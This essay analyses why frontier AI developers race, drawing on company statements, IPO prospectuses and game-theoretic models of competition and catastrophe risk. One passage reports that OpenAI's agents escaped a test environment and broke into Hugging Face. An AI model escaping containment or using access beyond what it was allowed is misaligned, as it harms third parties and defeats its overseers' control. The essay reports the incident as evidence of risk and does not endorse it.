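# Why AI developers race: competition, overconfidence and the risk of displacing themselves

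## Why developers' behaviour needs explaining

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable yet built. The best known in late 2026 are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them. Leaders of several of these companies say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet their companies spend enormous sums making it more capable.

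Alan Turing predicted in 1951, long before today's AI companies existed, that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of three leading AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, though Meta's leaders did not sign.

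Four terms describe what these companies are working towards and how they compete. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. One such system could do a family's tax return as well as an accountant and teach the children physics as well as a teacher. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. A chess program on an ordinary phone is already far better than a grandmaster, but only at chess. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. A *race* is a contest in which each developer gains by being ahead of the others and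 can go faster by taking less care.

### Warning and accelerating at once

OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes (Pachocki, 2026). He added that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to act as humans would want) or monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because the company believes "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research".

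OpenAI's figures from those weeks show no sign of a slowdown. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) notes that, on the day the essay appeared, the company reported that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, worked 3.1 days for every day a person worked. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per head than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, three days before the essay.

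Pachocki's position was consistent. He was careful to say that he was describing where the current path leads and what a company must do to keep its place on it, not recommending a great acceleration as the right *collective* course. The puzzle is therefore the gap between what a developer thinks everyone should do and what it does itself. Six days later, Amodei (2026) described a similar tension in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that building AI "too fast is reckless", but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

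Apart from the risk of catastrophe, developers have reason to hesitate because they are building substitutes for themselves, which could lower the value of their own well-paid skills. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. By September, Anthropic was saying publicly that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). One employee told colleagues that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters", but the same person also had days when everything broke and automation seemed much less advanced.

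### Who "the developer" is

Several groups decide how fast AI advances, and they stand to gain and lose different things. Describing a company as if it had one mind and one motive leaves out these differences.

Founders hold unusual power over their companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's prospectus for its first public sale of shares that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the outside trust that helps govern it. A founder in that position can act on conviction or vanity for longer than most chief executives could.

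Investors have put $141 billion into Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's count. Because they can sell, someone who expects to hold shares for three years can profit from a race whose worst results would come in year five. Investors' views also reach the company through the share price. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow there, pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that even leaders who sincerely wanted to slow down would face market pressure not to. AI stocks fell the week those leaders called for a slower pace.

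Employees have salaries, shares, interesting problems and a reputation to make, and unlike the company, they can leave. Governments back them all and have their own fears. Curi and colleagues reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." American politicians also have a domestic stake, because investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US output in 2027, according to a projection cited by Martin.

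A company may race even if no one involved wants a race. The chief executive fears a rival, the investor wants to sell their stake at a profit, the researcher likes the problem, and the government official is thinking about competition with China. An explanation that is right about one of them can be wrong about the others.

### Three families of explanation

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides some terms for distinguishing the explanations. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at one in ten can still calculate that going ahead has a positive expected value, if the gain is large enough and the developer counts only its own share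 of the loss.

That last condition involves an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the choice, as when a late party keeps the neighbours awake. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would be an externality, since it would fall on billions of people who never worked for an AI company, but some would fall on the developers themselves. Selfishness explains pollution well enough, because a factory owner can live upwind of the smoke. It doesn't fully explain the behaviour of developers who expect extinction, because they would die too.

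A *dominant strategy* is an option that serves a player best whatever the others do. At a concert, standing gives a better view whether the row in front sits or stands. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing alone. Once everyone at the concert is standing, anyone who sits down loses their view. An equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another outcome. The whole audience might prefer that everyone stayed seated, for example, but nobody can bring that about alone. Martin thinks the AI companies see their own position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", a game in which both players end up worse off by following their dominant strategies than if both had held back.

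If competition explains the race, developers see the dangers correctly but keep going because a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind without making anyone safer. Anthropic's stated position fits this explanation. Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause by one laboratory would change who is in front and accomplish little else, and that they expect Anthropic would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

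One possible explanation is that developers race because they believe something false. They may be wrong about the chance of catastrophe, their own skill at averting it, their odds of coming first, or who will keep the winnings. They can make one of these errors without the others. For example, a founder might judge the danger accurately but wrongly assume that a company run largely by AI would still answer to its founder.

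Developers may have the facts right but care more about something else. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Someone who thinks in those terms would expect people to die because of each year of delay. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching project at the University of Texas, gives a more self-interested example of a senior employee at an AI start-up who saw a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it, and explained that "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car". Preferences can also explain why researchers would build AI that could replace them. A researcher may regard AI that does research as the point of their career, much as a physician might welcome a vaccine that emptied the ward.

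Two hypothetical changes would pull these accounts apart.

| Explanation | Every rival verifiably slows down | Sound evidence corrects the developer's beliefs about risks and gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | The developer slows too | It keeps racing, because it already held those beliefs |
| Error | It keeps going while it thinks its work safe and profitable | It slows, even alone |
| Preference | It keeps going | It keeps going |

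In the meantime, we can look for weaker signs. If competition drives the pace, we would expect a developer with a long lead to slow down and one with a close rival to cut corners. If error drives it, each developer should rate itself the most careful, which cannot be true of all of them. If preference drives it, developers should hurry even when they have no close rivals, and should resist limits that bind everyone equally.

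Nobody has yet run the experiment in the middle column. Something like the one on the right happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Curi and colleagues reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. Amodei named the incident as one of two reasons he came to favour a slower pace. So some belief was wrong, or at least too comfortable, and the evidence changed it. But Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was admitting outside evaluators. Limits on speed would wait for agreement among companies. The competition account predicts roughly this behaviour, in which a developer corrects a belief and then offers to slow down if others do too. But a company that preferred to carry on, and knew that agreement was unlikely, could make the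 same offer.

### What can count as evidence of motive

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to fake. Their audiences include customers, recruits, regulators and investors. Quartz read an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 partly as "a positioning statement", and Amodei himself notes that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to suit the company. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Curi and colleagues quote, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. A statement is better evidence when it hurts the speaker, or when the speaker would lose a lot by lying.

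Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that Anthropic used about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its share prospectus to describe threats to its business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. This is better evidence than a speech, because investors can sue over dangers that a company knew about and left out. But the threat of lawsuits also gives lawyers a reason to list everything. The disclosure shows that Anthropic was unwilling to omit the risk, but not how much the risk affects its decisions. Readers also disagree about the tone of the warnings. Nolan considered them perhaps the wildest that any company going public had made, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing the danger down to sound like a normal business.

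Private correspondence is often franker than public statements, but it reaches the public mostly through lawsuits and leaks, so someone with an interest in the outcome chose which messages to release. Even in private, a writer may be trying to recruit a colleague, calm a funder or win an argument, and a founder who warns of a dangerous rival may be doing so to raise money.

Models and experiments provide a different sort of evidence, about what a motive *could* do. A game-theoretic model can show that competition is enough to make people race even when they all see the danger, but not that competition drives a particular company. Many different sets of gains and losses lead to the same behaviour, and the modeller chooses which to assume. Experiments can establish cause because the researcher changes one condition and holds the rest fixed, but a volunteer playing an hour-long game for a small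 payment may not behave like the founder of a trillion-dollar company.

Actions deserve the most weight when the people taking them give something up, but even these are ambiguous. Altman said in September 2026 that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, which is a real sacrifice unless the company also had commercial reasons to wait. The timing of a resignation can also make its motive unclear. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's choice between "exit" (leaving an institution) and "voice" (trying to change it from within), and observed that the longer someone has taken part, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from a late wish for absolution.

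Two cases from that month come close to a controlled comparison. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but he stayed. Both believe in the danger, but judging by their posts, they seem to disagree about Anthropic's conduct. Coxon wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly", while Hubinger wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best".

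## What developers hope to gain

The *prize* in an AI race is whatever money, influence or achievement a developer expects to gain by finishing first. Some of what developers want from AI would reach them, or the world, even if a rival built it first. Such gains are a good reason to build AI but a poor reason to cut corners to win the race.

### Money

In 2015 Sam Altman predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that "great companies" would come first, according to Ethics Unwrapped. One such company, Anthropic, made the largest stock-market debut on record in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The offering and a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised a final total of about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s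 IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI, which has postponed its own public offering, was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion.

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to present investors with a far larger sum, a *total addressable market* of more than $30 trillion. This is the revenue a company would take in each year if it won every possible customer. Anthropic was counting all the work that AI models could do, so the figure amounts to the value of the human labour they might replace (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). It is about a quarter of the world's annual output. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, all the listed technology companies in the United States together earned $2.4 trillion last year.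 One investor told Nolan that professionals would treat the number as a kind of mission statement and make their own forecasts. It is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic expects to earn, but it shows what the company thought would attract investors.

Developers have also taken on bills that make slowing down expensive. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes almost $650 billion for computing. From the same prospectus, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counts $417 billion in future leases, while Mowshowitz puts all the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The contracts require minimum payments even if Anthropic leaves the computers idle, but many of its customers pay by use and can leave when they like. If a pause sent those customers to a rival, Anthropic would still owe the minimum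 payments.

Technology executives have said they worry more about spending too little than too much. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", reasoning that Google could find other uses for any spare data centres. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in being too slow. Both men were talking about commercial risk, and did not account for the chance of a catastrophe, if that also rises with spending.

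AI developers can make money without coming first. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn money from a competitor's models. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through their online marketplaces.

The technology writer John Gruber (2026), however, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that the offering makes sense only to someone who believes that Anthropic is about to win a race to superintelligence and that the first superintelligence will take over the world. But profit growth alone could justify the share price. Fortune (2026) reported that the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, trades at about 34 times its past year's profits, or 25 times its expected profits. At those ratios, a company worth $1.5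 trillion needs annual profits of roughly $44–60 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and its adjusted operating margin of 11%, both of which Mowshowitz cites, imply about $7 billion a year, so profits would have to grow six- to eightfold. A forecast reported by Euronext puts Anthropic's revenue in 2028 at $190–200 billion. If the company kept a quarter of that as profit, its profits would fall within the required range.

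To make money, a developer would still have to stay near the front. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. So the financial motive better explains why developers fear falling behind than why they race to be first.

### Benefit to others and the pleasure of discovery

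Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A cancer patient would benefit equally from a cure whichever company's model found it. If Anthropic would find it in January and a rival in March, Anthropic's contribution is two months of earlier treatment. Those two months could save many lives, but a founder thinking about the good their company will do may be counting the whole value of the cure, which is much greater. The contribution is larger if the rival would have kept the cure from people or caused a disaster on the way, but whether it would have done so is a judgment about the rival's character.

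Amodei accepts some delay. He wrote that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make AI safer. Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. The sale went ahead two months later. But a company could sell shares and still train its models slowly, so the pace of Anthropic's research is better evidence of Amodei's priorities than the sale is.

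Some researchers build AI because they find the problem irresistible. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, said that people who come across something "technically sweet" will "go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only once it works. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, told the New Yorker in 2015 that he could give the usual arguments for his research, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New York Times reported in 2023 that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous. By then he had stopped doing so, and had left Google to speak about the risks.

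The pleasure of discovery explains why talented people join frontier AI developers, and why they stay despite their worries, better than it explains why the companies hurry. Researchers can enjoy solving a problem that someone else has already solved. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so two teams can make the same discovery and both be thrilled. But researchers do need enough computers to try out their ideas, and few other employers can provide them.

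Before the present boom, AGI projects also most often gave benefit and discovery as their public goals. Seth Baum's 2017 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, found 45 projects trying to build AGI. Academic projects tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge, and corporate ones to benefit humanity. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects, with the same two goals dominant. Both surveys came before ChatGPT and recorded only what projects chose to publish. Companies have an incentive to publicise goals such as curing disease and to leave out motives such as a founder's wish to be famous.

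### Fame and power

Fame depends more on coming first than any other gain does. Lawyers for Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, but few people today have heard of Gray. The journalist Andrew Marantz, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped, wrote that holding back from building something is "no way to get into the history books". Marantz also reported Elon Musk's view that if someone is going to build AGI, he might as well try to be the first. That remark could reflect vanity, but it could also mean that Musk trusts himself more than his rivals.

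Fame is also unusual because there would be just as much of it to win if every developer slowed down by the same amount, since one of them would still come first. A founder who cared only about fame would have little reason to oppose a limit that applied to everyone, unless it helped a rival catch up.

Developers rarely say that they want power, so their actions are better evidence. In February 2025 Musk, who already had an AI company, offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Anthropic's founders, as the previous section described, kept enough votes to continue running the company after selling shares in it. These actions suggest that control mattered to them, but don't prove a desire for power, because people also seek control to protect a mission from shareholders who don't share it.

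Being first matters more for some kinds of power than for others. Any frontier developer can influence laws and industry standards, even without the best model in the world. Karpf argues, for example, that Amodei's proposals for regulating AI would all benefit Anthropic. According to Quartz, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". One company could keep that power to itself, and so have power over everyone else, only if it got so far ahead that the others could never catch up. Even then, the AI might end up controlling the company's founders.

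### Does the first to arrive take nearly everything?

If the first developer to build AGI would win nearly all the money, credit and power, even a small chance of coming first could seem worth great danger. Anthropic made a version of this claim in a 2023 pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

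So far, rivals have kept catching up with the leader. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June 2026, according to ProPakistani, an Anthropic model topped the index for the first time in two years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, then scored 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it with a record 174 on its release on 9 November, but on 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's five-point lead equalled about four months of normal progress, and it lasted about a week. Two earlier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both scored 53 on a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

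Developers with much less money aren't far behind either. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best of these trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, and in late 2026 the gap is still a matter of months. Followers can also learn from the leader's model through *distillation*, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on its answers. Fried reports that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and that some experts suspect much of this was distillation. Some of Anthropic's revenue therefore probably came from competitors using its models to catch up.

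Recursive self-improvement could make a short lead matter much more. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one always two months behind the other. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 12% more capable than the follower's at any given moment. If AI takes over the research and capability starts to double every month, the leader's AI is four times as capable, and the leader can do far more in those two months. It might win the follower's customers and outbid it for computer chips, which would lengthen the delay. The leader could also keep its best models private so that nobody could distil them.

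AI research appears to be speeding up. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can complete by itself has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In one of the company's tests, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude made it about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

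But a faster program is only one part of research. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the pace of the whole. If AI did half of a project's work instantly, the project would still take half as long as before. Anthropic already has this problem because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. Claude's judgement is also uneven. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the model did better only about 20% of the time. A shortage of chips or electricity could also slow everyone down. The Scientific American headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reflects the divided opinion.

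Even if progress becomes very fast, a developer would need to be ahead already to gain an advantage over its rivals. Amodei wrote that self-improvement is starting across the industry, so those rivals may be speeding up at the same time. If capability doubled every month, an eight-day lead, like the one in November, would make the leader's AI only about 20% better.

The most useful evidence would be how long the second developer takes to reach the first's level as AI takes over more of the research. If self-improvement favours the leader, that gap should widen. Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, and OpenAI still drew level in November. That counts against the belief so far, although Claude was not yet leading most of the work. It would also help to know how much research speeds up when a company adds AI researchers without adding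 chips, since that would show whether the supply of chips limits progress.

A brief technical lead may be enough to win lasting customers. EconoTimes reports that businesses spend almost twice as much on direct access to Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's, although the two companies' best models are about equally capable. This spending gap would confirm the idea if it lasted several years while the technical lead passed between companies. It is harder for outsiders to tell who leads technically, because published scores leave out unreleased models. Amodei has promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic, where they could measure such models, but they would need the same access at its rivals to know who was ahead.

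## How competition can make racing rational even when everyone loses

A developer can judge the danger correctly, expect to lose by racing, and still find that racing is its best choice. Economists and game theorists have built several models of how this happens, whose conclusions differ on basic questions such as whether the risk of a worse catastrophe would deter anyone. A small worked example, the *two-developer game*, helps show where these differences come from.

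### The two-developer game

Two equally able developers are trying to build AGI. Each chooses once whether to go fast or slow, without knowing the other's choice. The prize is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it has a 90% chance. Going fast also means testing less, so the probability of disaster rises from 5% if both go slow to 25% if one goes fast and 40% if both do. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each developer D, its *catastrophe cost*, whoever built the AI.

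Suppose D is 80. If both developers go slow, each has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster and then a 50% chance of winning 100, which is worth 47.5. Subtracting 4 for the 5% chance of losing 80 leaves an expected value of 43.5. The same calculation gives a developer's expected value in the other three cases.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer goes slow | 43.5 | −12.5 |
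| Developer goes fast | 47.5 | −2 |

Each developer does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Against a slow rival, it can expect to gain 47.5 instead of 43.5, and against a fast one, to lose 2 instead of 12.5. Both therefore go fast and expect to lose 2 each, although they could expect to gain 43.5 each if both went slow. Quitting wouldn't help, because a developer that shut down while its rival kept going fast would still face a 25% chance of losing 80, an expected loss of 20.

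A larger loss from disaster, D, would change their choices. Against a slow rival, going fast raises a developer's expected winnings from 47.5 to 67.5, a gain of 20, but makes disaster 20 percentage points more likely. Going fast is therefore worthwhile only if 0.2 × D is less than 20, which means D is below 100. Against a fast rival, going fast raises expected winnings from 7.5 to 30, a gain of 22.5, and makes disaster 15 percentage points more likely, so it is worthwhile only if D is below 150.

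| Catastrophe cost | Best choice if the rival goes slow | Best choice if the rival goes fast | Situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 100 | Fast | Fast | Race trap |
| 100 to 150 | Slow | Fast | Trust dilemma |
| Above 150 | Slow | Slow | Both go slow |

In a *race trap*, or prisoner's dilemma, each developer does best by racing, although all would be better off if all slowed down. In a *trust dilemma*, each developer prefers to go slow if it expects the others to do so, and to race otherwise. If D is 120, for example, a developer facing a slow rival gets 41.5 by going slow and 37.5 by going fast. Against a fast rival, it loses 22.5 by going slow and 18 by going fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. Neither has reason to stay if he expects the other to leave to chase a hare.

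D determines the odds a founder would need to accept a bet between the prize and the catastrophe. A founder whose D is 100 would just about accept a 50% chance of winning, while one whose D is 150 would need a 60% chance. Few people would bet their own life on a coin toss, so a founder who equates disaster with extinction probably has a D well above 150. With these probabilities, developers would fall into the race trap only if they expected to survive the disaster in reasonable comfort or underestimated the risk.

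Other people's losses don't affect any of these choices, because D covers only what the developer itself would suffer. Even if the developers didn't care about disaster itself, so that D was zero, both would be worse off for racing. Each would get 30 if both went fast and 47.5 if both went slow, because a disaster also destroys the prize.

### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Real developers can skip one safety test or all of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this by letting each team choose any level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, and loses to a less capable team with capability 1.2 and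 safety 0.4, which scores 0.8. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so the probability of disaster in this example is 60%.

A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. The value of a rival's success depends on the hostility between the teams, which Armstrong and colleagues call *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own and has no reason to cut corners. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

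Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take every precaution. A team that reduced its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it would gain nothing.

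If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take risks. A weak team seldom wins, so it loses little by making its wins more dangerous. With these numbers, each team's best level of safety is half its capability, and the overall risk of disaster is 33%.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk rises to 42%. The more capable team always wins, but it can't be very careful if the other team is close behind. To overtake, the runner-up has to be less safe than the leader by more than the gap in capability. At an enmity of 1, the leader can deter this only by keeping its own safety level no higher than its lead in capability. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

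The same formulas give the risk of disaster for less hostile teams and for a larger number of them.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. But when hostility is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own.

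Their results also depend on the strong assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) assume instead that a small lead only raises the chance of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. They also find that competitors who learn they are far apart may compete less, while those who learn they are level may cut corners to get ahead. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners helps less, so even level competitors have less reason to do it.

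Frontier developers know a lot about one another from published test scores, and Anthropic's lead in November lasted only about a week. In the model, two well-informed rivals that close together would take almost no precautions, but only if enmity is also high. A developer that fears extinction has low enmity in this sense, because losing to a rival is much better than dying. In the two-developer game with D at 80, winning is 100 better than losing and 180 better than a disaster, so enmity is 100/180, or about 0.56. Raising D to 900 would reduce it to 0.1. A worse disaster therefore makes these teams more careful, provided they recognise how bad it is.

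### More competitors and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources, such as money and computer chips, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed helps a firm reach AGI sooner, and so makes it more likely to be first, but leaves less for safety, which raises the chance of catastrophe.

If more firms share a fixed supply of chips, each firm has fewer chips but devotes a larger share of them to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

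If the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would also hit firms that had stayed out of the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Developers in the two-developer game likewise accept an expected loss of 2 because the alternative is to lose 12.5.

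Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes a catastrophe on AGI's arrival less likely only if the number of firms is below the critical size. Above that size, it makes a catastrophe more likely. This is probably because richer rivals bring AGI sooner for everyone. If firms expect to gain from AGI on average, its earlier arrival makes the race more valuable to them and gives them more to protect. If they expect to lose, the loss comes sooner and winning is their only consolation, so each puts still more into speed.

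This complicates proposals to limit the supply of chips. A limit would delay AGI however many firms there are, but if there are few, it could leave each with too little to spend on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. To know whether today's industry is above or below the critical size, a regulator would have to estimate the prize and the chance of catastrophe, and developers disagree widely about both.

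*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which improves the developer's chance of winning. But past some unknown level of looseness, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone, even if only one developer crosses that level. A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. So all developers settle at the same level of restriction, and how safe that level can be depends only on the developer that values winning most, not on how many developers there are.

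In this model, a race between two developers is generally more dangerous than a race among five. When two equally strong developers compete, one that makes its technology 1% more powerful can raise its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. With five developers the gain is 0.16 points, and with ten it is 0.09. The catastrophe would be just as bad for the developer in each case, so the temptation to risk it shrinks as the number of competitors grows. This argument is weaker if the prize is very large compared with the catastrophe, because a developer with more competitors also has a smaller expected prize to lose.

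In both models one developer is safer than two, but the models have opposite implications for merging five developers into two. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the merger would reduce the danger because less of the industry's resources would go into speed. In Polborn's, it would increase the danger because each of the two remaining developers would gain more from a small extra risk. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually add to the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams gamble, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

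### When a worse catastrophe deters nobody

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. In the last stage, two players could each deploy AGI. Suppose that deploying it costs 10 and that it has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the player that deployed it receives its whole value, V, and the other receives nothing. If it is unsafe, each player loses 100.

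The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × V, minus 20 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for the cost of deployment. The follower can expect to lose 20, because the catastrophe would strike it too. Both face the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it doesn't affect which position is better. Leading is better than following when 0.8 × V exceeds 10, so V must be above 12.5. But the leader makes an expected profit only when 0.8 × V exceeds 30, so V must be above 37.5.

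Tan calls the range between those two values the *suicide region*. If V is 30, for example, the leader deploys even though it expects to lose 6, because it would expect to lose 20 as the follower. Doubling the damage from a catastrophe to 200 leaves the first threshold at 12.5 and raises the second to 62.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss, without deterring anyone from deploying.

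Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account. A country that does not strike first can expect peace to continue, so the harm from a nuclear war is a reason only against attacking. The more destructive the war would be, the less attractive an attack becomes.

The harm from a catastrophe cancels out only if a player's own decision has no effect on the chance of one. If one player waits, the other must deploy an equally dangerous AGI just as soon. This assumption is hard to reconcile with another part of Tan's model, in which AGI becomes safer the longer people research its safety. If waiting delayed deployment even a little, it would reduce the danger, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect the player's choice.

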